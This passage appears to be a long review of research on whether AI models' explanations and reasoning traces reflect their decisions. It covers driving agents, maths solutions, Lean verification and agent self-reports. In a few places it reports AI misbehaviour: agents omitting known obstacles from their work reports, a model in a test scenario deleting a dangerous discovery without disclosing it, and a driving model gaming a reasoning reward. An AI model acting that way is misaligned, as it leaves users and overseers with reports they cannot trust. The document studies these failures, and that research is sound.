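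A single sentence could have the same effect. When the researchers added a statement that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that choice if its confidence in its eventual move was below 70 per cent. It still switched in 62.5 per cent of cases when its confidence was at least 95 per cent. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

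The contrast between driving and the grid task fits the pattern in mathematics, where answers depend more on written steps when a model cannot easily do without them. A car's speed and recent movement largely determine where it will be in three seconds, but to choose the right move on the grid, the model has to work out the route to the key and the door.

But the text did not show when the model had decided. In 753 decisions, Okcu and colleagues could identify the sentence where the model settled on its move in writing. In all but one, its preference had already stabilized before that sentence, typically 523 tokens earlier.

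Correct information can also fail to affect the action. In three cases, the model tried to move into a wall although, when asked, it correctly said that the way was blocked. The researchers selected these cases from the model's failures, so the cases do not show how common the problem is. The model also gave these answers in response to separate questions about the same position, and it may not have used that information when it chose its move.

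## What people can predict and judge from the text

If a self-driving car gives way whenever its text mentions a cyclist, and not otherwise, a passenger can use the text to anticipate the car and may not care whether the text caused the braking. This suggests that an explanation works in practice if its reader can predict what the system will do in new situations and knows when not to rely on it.

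Researchers call the predictive part of this standard simulatability. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that describes itself as refusing requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but an accurate description of it would let an auditor predict that the model will refuse a question about bath bombs and answer a dangerous request that avoids the word.

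### Guessing with and without the explanation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a simple version of the test. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and a new question about the same material, and guesses how the model will answer the new question. The reader then guesses again with the model's explanation of its original answer:

guess without explanation = P(x, y, x′)

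guess with explanation = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here P is the reader, x is the original input, y is the model's answer, x′ is the new input and e is the explanation. Suppose a reader is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them. Accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, and the number of mistakes falls by a third. Reporting only the 80 per cent would overstate the effect of the explanations, because it includes what the reader could already guess without them.

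The reader has to predict the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. An explanation that convinces the reader that the model understands the subject will therefore lower the reader's score if the model gets the new question wrong.

In studies of agents, readers usually predict the agent's next action. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people watched a video of a simulated car and chose its next actions from five options. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) compares how well 37 people with explanations and 33 without could identify the cause of an agent's mistake.

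All three studies also collected ratings, such as trust, as separate measures. A reader can rate how sensible a sentence sounds without thinking about any new case. People in the Frogger studies preferred text that could mention things outside the agent's view. Higher trust ratings are also an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. If an explanation makes passengers trust a car more even when the car is about to make a mistake, they are less likely to intervene in time.

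In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) also measure prediction and trust separately. Participants use a simplified version of a game-playing agent's policy to predict the agent's next action, then rate their trust in agents after watching them play. But someone who follows the simplified policy perfectly will still mispredict the original agent wherever the two policies differ.

### Predicting a rescue agent's next move

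The search and rescue study by Zhang and colleagues tested both prediction and preference. The participants, all university students, predicted an agent's next move without knowing its strategy, then read an explanation and predicted again. They saw explanations by a human expert, the two kinds of text by GPT-4, and the fixed-format version of the tree's tests.

The odds of being right were four times as high with GPT-4's tree-based text, so someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 80 per cent of the time. The reported standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 11 for this odds ratio, so the benefit could be modest or very large.

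The odds were about 14 times as high with the tree-based text as with text from raw observations, and about 4 times as high as with no explanation. If the two ratios are comparable, the odds with text from raw observations were only about 0.28 times the odds with no explanation (4 ÷ 14). Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison, and the ratios may not combine exactly because the analysis adjusted for other factors. But a drop is plausible, because a reader who believed GPT-4's usual assumption about rescue would make bad predictions about an agent that was exploring.

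Asking participants only which explanation they found more helpful would not have revealed this difference, because they had no significant preference between the two. They preferred the expert's explanations to the tree-based ones but did not predict significantly better with them, although a small difference could easily go undetected with 29 participants.

Preferences also varied between studies. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) compared the same four kinds of explanation in a study with 40 participants. They preferred the tree-based text to the text from raw observations, and did not prefer the expert's text to the tree-based text. These participants could see what happened after the agent's move, so the comparison did not test prediction.

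In the 2025 study, false statements did not significantly reduce the accuracy of people's predictions. The study also found that people could not reliably spot these statements, but this finding is uncertain. The odds ratio between what participants marked as false and what was actually false was 1.62, with a standard error that implies an interval from about 0.26 to 10.

An accurate explanation may also give little help in predicting an agent's next move. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 make predictions from the explanations too. They looked at 20 cases in which an agent that put rescue first was about to complete an immediate goal, such as clearing rubble. The tree-based explanations identified the agent's strategy and goal every time, but GPT-4 correctly predicted the following move from them in only 40 per cent of cases. It was right in 75 per cent when it used the less accurate explanations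 generated from raw observations. The tree's tests explain why the agent clears the rubble but often contain nothing about where it will go afterwards. An accurate explanation can therefore score poorly on a prediction test because it is too narrow.

Text about a whole policy may not help either, as the null result for the SySLLM summaries showed.

### Language models that explain themselves

In 2026, researchers applied the same test to language models' explanations of their own answers, often with other language models as the readers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from every model tested raised the readers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and corrected 11.0 to 36.5 per cent of their wrong predictions. The conclusion was the same for reasoning traces as for explanations written for users. The weakest models gave the least helpful explanations, but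 beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not consistently more helpful.

This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations contain information about how models decide. It is compatible with the experiments on hidden hints, since an incomplete explanation can still be informative. About two-thirds of the wrong predictions remained wrong even with the most helpful explanations.

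*Would this change your answer?* (2026), by contrast, found that explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the predictions of any of five language models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After the Qwen models were trained, their explanations helped the weaker readers but hurt the stronger ones. The trained models gave confident, specific accounts of what would change their behaviour, but these were often wrong, and believing them does more harm to a reader that already predicts well.

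The tasks may explain the disagreement. *Would this change your answer?* examines unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and contrasts this with work on classifying entries in structured tables. A table has a limited number of attributes, so an explanation can name the one that decided the answer, and researchers can vary it in new cases. In an open-ended prompt, almost any phrase could be the cause. This is a problem because users most need explanations for mistakes and unusual behaviour.

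Results with language models as readers may not hold for people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a prediction test with both kinds of reader. The paper treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. Text could contain information that some other program could extract but that neither a person nor a language model could use.

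### Passengers who read a wrong reason

The most relevant study on cars, *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024), concerns trust and reliance. Its 232 participants saw simulated drives with explanations, some of which contained errors. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a dissertation that includes the study, lists four outcomes: comfort in relying on the car, preference for relying on it over taking control, satisfaction with the explanation, and confidence in the car's driving.

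Errors in the explanations lowered all four ratings, and more serious errors and greater potential harm lowered them further. Participants rated the car's driving ability lower even though the driving was identical. People who already trusted self-driving cars, or knew more about them, gave higher ratings overall.

The ratings could fall only if participants noticed the errors, which suggests that people can sometimes tell when to distrust an explanation. Whether they should also trust the driving less depends on how the car works. If the car produces its text and trajectory from the same perception of the road, a sentence about a vehicle that isn't there may indicate a real fault. If a separate network writes the text, the error may be unrelated to the driving, and a passenger who takes over from a car that is driving well could make the journey more dangerous. Passengers normally can't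 tell which kind of car they are in.

Noticeable errors are also easier to deal with than explanations that are plausible but wrong. A passenger who can see the red light that an explanation mentions has no reason to suspect that the car slowed for something else. Kaufman and Kirsh measured people's stated preferences, not whether they took control, and none of the four outcomes measures how well passengers could predict the car's next manoeuvre. The case for introspective explanations in driving still rests largely on the assumption that they would help passengers predict the car's behaviour better.

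### Which steps of a solution look important

A reader of a mathematical solution has a different task, because the text already gives the answer. To learn how the model reached it, the reader would look for the decisive steps. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du and colleagues tested whether a reader could identify these steps from the text.

They defined a step's importance as its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

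A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question and everything written so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is that chance after step a is added. The check that exposed a wrong sign in the geometry solution had an advantage of 0.42.

With 50 restarts at each point, the standard error can be as large as 7 percentage points for each estimate and about 10 for the difference between two estimates, so a step could appear to matter by chance. To limit this, Du and colleagues looked for lasting jumps across the whole solution and counted a step as consequential only if there was at least a 95 per cent probability that its effect exceeded their 10-point threshold.

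Each model produced ten solutions to each of 180 problems, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. The main test used solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with its long reasoning mode off. Only about 2 per cent of the steps were consequential.

The readers were four language models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, which rated every step from −1 to 1. The researchers scored how well these ratings ranked the consequential steps above the others. Random ratings would score about 0.02. A perfect reader could not score 1, because the measurements are noisy. To estimate a realistic maximum, the researchers split the restarts into halves and tested how well one half predicted the labels derived from the other half, which gave around 0.6. On problems from the main collections, the best reader scored about a ninth of this maximum.

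The researchers then trained versions of the same four models on measured values from other solutions. These versions scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the maximum, on new solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on those with correct answers.

Suppose an engineer has time to inspect five of every thousand steps and lets one of the stronger trained readers choose them. In incorrect solutions, about three of the five would be consequential. In correct solutions, usually at most one would be, although the measurements suggest that three or four is possible. Du and colleagues suggest that consequential steps may be easier to find in incorrect solutions partly because they often state the final answer, which is easy to spot. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognize than the idea that made a solution work.

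No people took part, so the study does not directly measure what a mathematician could find. Larger trained readers did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text contains little of this information. This may be because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the text does not show. A student who marks a line as the key to the solution may be right about the mathematics even if the line has no advantage. The multiplication in the egg problem, for example, has no advantage because the model would write it in every attempt. An engineer who wants to know where the model nearly went wrong needs the advantage, and would have to run the model again to find it.

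Du and colleagues used the same method to test Qwen3-1.7B on 100 stories in which most people thought the author had behaved badly. When given a hint that the author had not behaved badly, the model sided with the author 95 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent without the hint. Only 15 per cent of responses contained a consequential step with the hint, compared with 58 per cent without it. Even a response that mentions the hint may therefore consist of steps that made no measurable difference to the answer.

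### Agents that report on their own work

Language-model agents now do long tasks that their users don't watch, and users rely on the agent's report afterwards to learn what it did and could not do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two models that did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the card describes the obstacles as "known", so the models had noticed the obstacles they left out.

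Suppose a user asks an agent to total a year's sales from twelve monthly files, but the March file is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports the result as the total. Nothing in the report would make the user suspicious. A tester can check the report against a record of the agent's actions, which shows the failed attempt to open the March file, but there is no comparable record of a model's reasons.

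Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models could often report the obstacles but didn't by default. A user who reads a report that mentions no obstacles still can't tell whether there were none or the model omitted them.

Progress on one kind of honesty may not extend to another. OpenAI earlier reported that GPT-6 Astra deceived users much less about its work, but cautioned that it had measured only one aspect of honesty.

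An omission can also be deliberate. In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models that they were research agents who had made and verified a major discovery, along with two or three ordinary ones. The models had to report to an organization whose reports often leaked to the military. When the discovery was dangerous, GPT-5.6 left it out of 93 per cent of its reports, and in 57 per cent of the episodes it also deleted the result without disclosing the deletion. Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the discovery and always disclosed it when they did.

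The scenario gives a model a reason to keep quiet, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work. Some people might approve of keeping quiet, but the organization would still receive a report that looked complete. In one episode, the agent deleted the only copy of a proof that could have broken much of today's encryption, then read the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings.

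## Checking a written solution without knowing how it was found

A reader can confirm that the answer to a mathematical problem is right without knowing anything about the model, by checking that every line of the solution follows from the question or from earlier lines. Such a solution justifies the answer even if it is unfaithful because the model found the answer another way and wrote the lines afterwards.

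A text can justify an answer, help a reader understand it, or report how the model found it, and it can do any one of these without the others. Suppose the problem is to add the odd numbers from 1 to 19.

One solution adds the numbers one at a time and writes down each total:

1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49, 64, 81, 100

The additions prove that the answer is 100, but they don't explain why every total is a square number. If the model remembered the answer, they also misdescribe what it did.

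Another solution starts with a single square tile. Three more tiles around two of its sides make a 2 × 2 square, five more make a 3 × 3 square, "and so on". A reader can see from this why the totals are squares, but the text covers only the first three odd numbers, so it is not yet a valid argument for all ten. The identity k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1 would complete it, because it shows that adding the kth odd number to (k − 1)² gives k².

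A third text might read "I remembered that the answer is 100." If that is what happened, the text is faithful, but it doesn't prove or explain the answer.

### Verifiers and step-by-step feedback

In principle, checking an argument requires no judgement. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Solutions written for people skip most of these steps, so the checker has to decide which gaps are harmless.

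In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to check solutions to school word problems. One model wrote many solutions to a problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. Like DeepSeek-R1's reward, the verifier's training labels depended only on the final answer, so a solution with mistakes that cancelled out was still labelled correct.

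Hunter Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had people label individual steps instead. Their 2023 dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels, each marking a step as correct and useful, neutral, or incorrect. A verifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these estimates is the solution's score. Three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 score about 0.49, so one doubtful step lowers the score of the whole solution. The labels don't measure whether the model used a step to reach its answer.

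Scores for steps can differ from scores for answers. For *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 puzzle-like problems and listed the claims, usually four or five, that any correct solution to each one needs. Gemini-3-Pro then checked solutions by 14 models against these lists. On final answers alone, the best score was 5.8 out of 10. When steps counted for 70 per cent of the score, the best was 5.14 and the average was 4.36. Some of this difference may be due to length rather than bad reasoning, because the formula also deducts marks when a solution is much longer or shorter than the reference.

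### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a general language model to judge the steps. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well this works. They took 450 PRM800K solutions in which people had approved every step, and had a language model replace one step in the middle of each with a plausible line that did not follow. For example, "5! = 120" might become "4! = 24", which is true but the wrong calculation at that point.

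In one test, the judge saw a single step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In another, it read the whole solution and named the faulty step, if there was one. The researchers also ran both tests on the unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | Rejected the altered step | Rejected the original step | Named the exact faulty step | Reported a fault in an unaltered solution |
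|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The false alarms in the last column make a judge's warning much less informative. When given whole solutions, o4-mini flagged 94.2 per cent of the altered ones and 40.4 per cent of the unaltered ones as faulty. If half the solutions in a batch were faulty, about 70 per cent of its warnings would be correct (94.2 ÷ (94.2 + 40.4)).

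The judges were worse at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted 70 per cent of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. The judges' average scores ranged from 2.91 to 3.29. The reference score was 2.17, but it came from GPT-4.1 with access to the deleted steps, not from people. All the judges are models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

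Mittal and Arike call a solution faithful if each step follows from the earlier ones and no essential step is missing. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. If the model remembered the answer, the list of running totals is faithful only in Mittal and Arike's sense.

### Translating steps into Lean

A proof assistant checks a proof without relying on a judge's opinion. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant. A small program at its core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules.

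Someone, or some model, first has to translate the prose. One of the examples in *FaithformBench*, a 2026 study of such translations, is a step about three real numbers: if a is greater than b, and b is greater than c, then a must be greater than c. In Lean, the claim becomes:

theorem transitivity : ∀ (a b c : ℝ) (p : a > b) (q : b > c), a > c

The kernel can check a proof of this line, but not whether the line means the same as the English sentence. If the English sentence wrongly concluded that c > a, a faithful translation would contain the same mistake, and Lean could then expose it. A translator that corrected the line to a > c would hide the mistake.

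In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction and measure how often it happens. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and had a language model make each one false with a small change. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate program tried to prove or refute each translation. If the program proved the translation of a false step, the system that translated it had probably corrected the step.

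In one case, the prose concerned a number x for which 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers changed a correct value of 45 to 51. Kimina, a system trained specifically for translation, treated x as a real number in the correct version but as a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any claim follows logically from an impossible assumption, so Lean could accept the false claim.

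The researchers combine the failures into one figure:

minimum share of unfaithful translations = ½ (correct steps that became false) + ½ (false steps that became true) + (failed translations)

Each term is a proportion. If 4 per cent of correct steps became false, 30 per cent of false steps became true and 8 per cent of translations failed, the figure would be 2 + 15 + 8 = 25 per cent. It is a minimum because a translation can be true when it should be true and still be about something else. A system that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would score perfectly. ("Faithful" has yet another meaning here, namely that the Lean statement has the same meaning as the prose.)

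All four specialized translators often corrected false steps when translating them into Lean, and those that translated correct steps best did so most often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training the translators to produce provable Lean code. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected false steps much less often. Silent correction is especially harmful when the goal is to find errors in a reasoning trace, because it lets false steps pass the check.

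Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a group of Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into some 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Translating a whole proof is safer in one respect than translating a reasoning trace, because a mistranslated step in the middle can't make a false theorem pass. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, experts need to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses. In a reasoning trace, the question is whether each step is right, so every translation needs checking.

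### The proofs of October and November 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by an AI model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Many came with Lean code. Three that did not had to be withdrawn because of a sign error, according to Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, in his Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

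Buzzard sets four tests for a claim that Lean has checked a proof. The formal statement has to match the theorem in the paper, the code has to compile, it has to prove that statement and not another, and it must not exploit a bug in Lean. As of November, nobody had applied these tests systematically to OpenAI's papers. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Buzzard's count of 290 results with Lean code, of which around 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

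The Riemann hypothesis passed all four tests. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this 1859 conjecture places all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, on a single line. This limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

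The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two programs confirmed that it proves that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

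None of this required a record of how Claude found the proof, and the same is true of OpenAI's papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of those papers came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, and they object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". Marcus (2026) complains in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that without knowing the procedure or the failure rate, nobody can tell whether the system would work outside mathematics. That is a fair criticism of the release as evidence about the model, but it gives no reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has checked.

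### Do such proofs bring understanding?

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that an unreadable proof "fails to function as a proof at all". (This is Richard Lipton, not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.) They write that a Lean certificate conveys a single bit of information, which is whether the proof was verified. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof.

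They make three objections. The first is that a formal statement may be wrong even when its proof is perfect. Leonhard Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces, but it fails for a picture frame, which gives 0, and for a cube with a hollow inside, which gives 4. Mathematicians needed another century to find a definition that excludes such cases. This is a serious objection to the October papers, and the 38 results without their main theorem support it. It is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal statement is short and existed before the proof.

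DeMillo and Lipton's second objection is that Lean is itself software that someone has to trust. In the summer of 2026, invalid AI-generated proofs passed its checks, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and an independent checker missed the errors too. The checks on the Riemann proof answer much of this objection, but people still have to trust the proof that the checkers are sound. DeMillo and Lipton also say mathematicians must trust the AI reasoning that produced the argument. This seems wrong, since a sound kernel rejects an invalid proof whatever produced it.

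The third objection would remain even if Lean were flawless. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a proof is useful because other people learn techniques from it and apply them elsewhere, and that a graduate student can learn nothing from millions of lines of code. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, add that a proof traditionally gives each mathematician a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He contrasts it with a claim from the writer David Bessis, that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice, which anyone can become convinced of by trying and failing to picture a third crossing.

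Hales, by contrast, values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and formal proof serves both. Long before AI, mathematicians also relied on results that nobody fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups fills tens of thousands of pages, and no one person had understood all of it. When the company Axiom Math formalized it in November 2026, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, according to Quanta Magazine. A certificate is a stronger reason to accept such a theorem than the reputation of the people who proved it.

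Others expect understanding to come later. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers once they understood them. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains the new ideas in the Riemann proof. Aaronson expects this work to take years.

Both sides agree that 17 million lines of code explain nothing to a person as they stand. They disagree about whether the code is worth having before anyone can explain it, and whether anyone will bother to explain it. There is some reason to worry that no one will. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that researchers were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are optimistic about AI but warn that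 a badly done rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

If someone writes a readable account of the Riemann proof, it will probably not describe how Claude found it, because good expositions leave out most of the search. The account could still be valid and teach mathematicians a great deal.

### What would justify a move or a manoeuvre?

Some reasons given for moves in games can almost be proved. If a chess program's explanation is that a sacrifice forces checkmate in three moves, another program can check this by trying every reply. Khan and colleagues' explanations prove that an action is best, if the designers described the task correctly. But "this puts pressure on the king" has no proof, and Press and Golubev could test only whether such features are more common in winning positions.

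For a car, traffic rules justify some actions directly. A program can compare a recording with the rule that cars stop at red lights. Simulation can justify others by showing what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a car slows from 14 to 10 metres per second because a pedestrian 15 metres ahead might step out. Its stopping distance is

distance = v t + v² / (2b)

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and b the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 23.3 metres to stop from the higher speed and 13.3 metres from the lower one. Slowing down therefore made the difference between hitting the pedestrian and stopping in time, if the pedestrian had stepped out.

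The calculation can't show whether the pedestrian was likely enough to step out to justify slowing down. Most people would approve of slowing down for a one in fifty chance, but a car that did so for a one in ten million chance would have to crawl past everyone on the pavement. The chance depends on where the pedestrian was looking and on how people behave, and there are no axioms for either. Two simulators with different assumptions about pedestrians could give opposite answers, and the pedestrian staying on the pavement would not show that either was wrong.

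Even a perfect justification would leave more questions open for a car's action than for a theorem. Once someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis, other mathematicians can rely on it however the proof was found. But a passenger who learns that the car was right to slow down on one street still doesn't know whether it slowed for the pedestrian, and so whether it will slow for the next one.

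## Can training make the text match the decision?

A driving model might write that it is stopping for a pedestrian and then plan to accelerate. Supervised training does little to prevent this, because the model learns to reproduce recorded explanations and paths but isn't penalized when its own explanation and path disagree. Reinforcement learning can discourage such contradictions by using a program to check whether the two agree and rewarding the model when they do.

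Several driving models use such a reward. In *STEER* (2026), it is 1 if the decision in the text fits the path and 0 if it doesn't. *WorkDrive* (2026), which deals with roadworks, compares the stated manoeuvre with the average curvature of the path. The validator in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) also checks part of the reason, requiring the model to slow down or stop if it lists an obstacle directly in its way.

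### Three rewards for Alpamayo-R1

The best-documented example is the last training stage of NVIDIA's model, which writes a short explanation before it plans a path. *Alpamayo-R1* describes three rewards, which the researchers combined using GRPO:

- For reasoning quality, a large reasoning model compares the text with the dataset's explanation of the same scene and grades it from 0 to 5. Full marks require the same behaviour and the same causes.
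- For consistency, a program converts the path into basic actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering. Otherwise, or if the program can't interpret the text, it is 0.
- For trajectory quality, the path should stay close to the human driver's and avoid collisions and jerky movement.

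The researchers tried different combinations on a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model. The safety reward in the last row penalizes unsafe or physically implausible paths.

| Training | Path error | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
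| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When training rewarded only the reasoning, its grade rose by 45 per cent, but the text matched the path less often. The model had learned to write reasoning that the judge graded highly without driving accordingly, much as Lipton feared. Adding the consistency reward raised agreement to 0.85, 37 per cent higher than the supervised model's, and reduced the path error by 9.4 per cent.

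Like the safety check that NVIDIA suggests, the consistency reward covers the manoeuvre but not the reason for it. A model can earn the reward either by changing its path to fit the text or by learning to describe the path it was going to plan anyway. Only the first makes the text part of the decision, though a passenger might be content with the second.

### Better driving without better reasons

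In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Matthew Foutter and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning along with its driving. They ran versions of Alpamayo from before and after this training on 200 recorded scenes. An annotator looked at the image and judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then compared the errors in the two versions' paths, sideways and along the road.

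The path's sideways error fell most reliably when the new explanation was better than the old one. But it also often fell when the explanation stayed the same, when both explanations were wrong about the scene, and even when the old explanation was better.

The 200 scenes are divided among six categories, so some comparisons are based on few cases. The result also doesn't prove that the path doesn't depend on the text, since training could have improved the planning in scenes where the text was already good enough. But it means that better driving scores are not evidence of better explanations.

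Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve performance. In their example, a car's stated reason for changing lanes is that a fallen tree blocks its lane. If this reasoning is faithful, the car should drive straight on when the tree is gone.

### Five checks along a chain

To train for faithfulness, the researchers had their own planner write its reasoning in a fixed order. From the observation o, it writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification for what it will do (z₂) and a decision about speed and steering (z₃). It then produces the path (a), as 24 points covering six seconds. In a strictly faithful planner, each stage would depend only on the one before:

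p(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

If someone replaced the decision "keep lane" with "turn right" in such a planner, the car would have to turn right, because the image could not influence the path by any other route. No practical planner could meet this definition literally, since "keep lane" doesn't specify where the lane goes. Foutter and colleagues also consider it impractical to train directly for this property, which would require controlled changes to the text. They check instead whether the parts agree:

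1. The description fits the image.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The decision follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the decision.
5. The path does what the justification describes, such as slowing down.

Each check R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the overall score is their product:

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

One failure therefore makes the whole score zero.

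The paper includes a short proof that a strictly faithful planner must score 1. If each stage comes only from the stage before, everything in it must be traceable to that earlier stage, so a perfect judge would pass every link. But an unfaithful planner could also score 1. It could choose its path directly from the image and separately write a description, justification and decision that all fit. The text would pass every check although it had played no part in the choice.

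Even the proof that passing is necessary assumes that each stage follows correctly from the last, which leaves out cases where the planner makes a mistake. For example, a planner that brakes for a signpost it has misidentified as a cyclist would fail the first check, even if its text correctly states why it braked. A low score could therefore mean that the text misreports the decision, or that it accurately reports a decision based on a misreading of the road.

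### Training with Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter critic called Pinocchio to estimate the probability that each check passes. Half of its 40,000 training examples were unaltered explanations from Gemini 3.1 Pro or the planner, and the other half contained deliberate contradictions. Gemini labelled each check as a pass or a failure. On a sample of 100 examples, its labels matched the majority view of four people in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check.

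Gemini's instructions for the second check differ from the definition. Under them, Gemini judges whether the justification fits the image and ignores the description, so none of the labels measures whether the justification follows from the description.

The planner's reward combines the path error with the critic's five probabilities cᵢ, plus a term for using the right format:

reward = −(path error) + Σᵢ log cᵢ + format reward

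Taking logarithms turns the product of the checks into a sum and penalizes clear failures heavily. The planner's penalty is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1.

The researchers trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They also trained four versions from the same starting point with other rewards.

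| Reward | Path error | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Path error | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Agreement with reference explanations | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reasoning that predicts the answer | 5.55 m | 25.0% |
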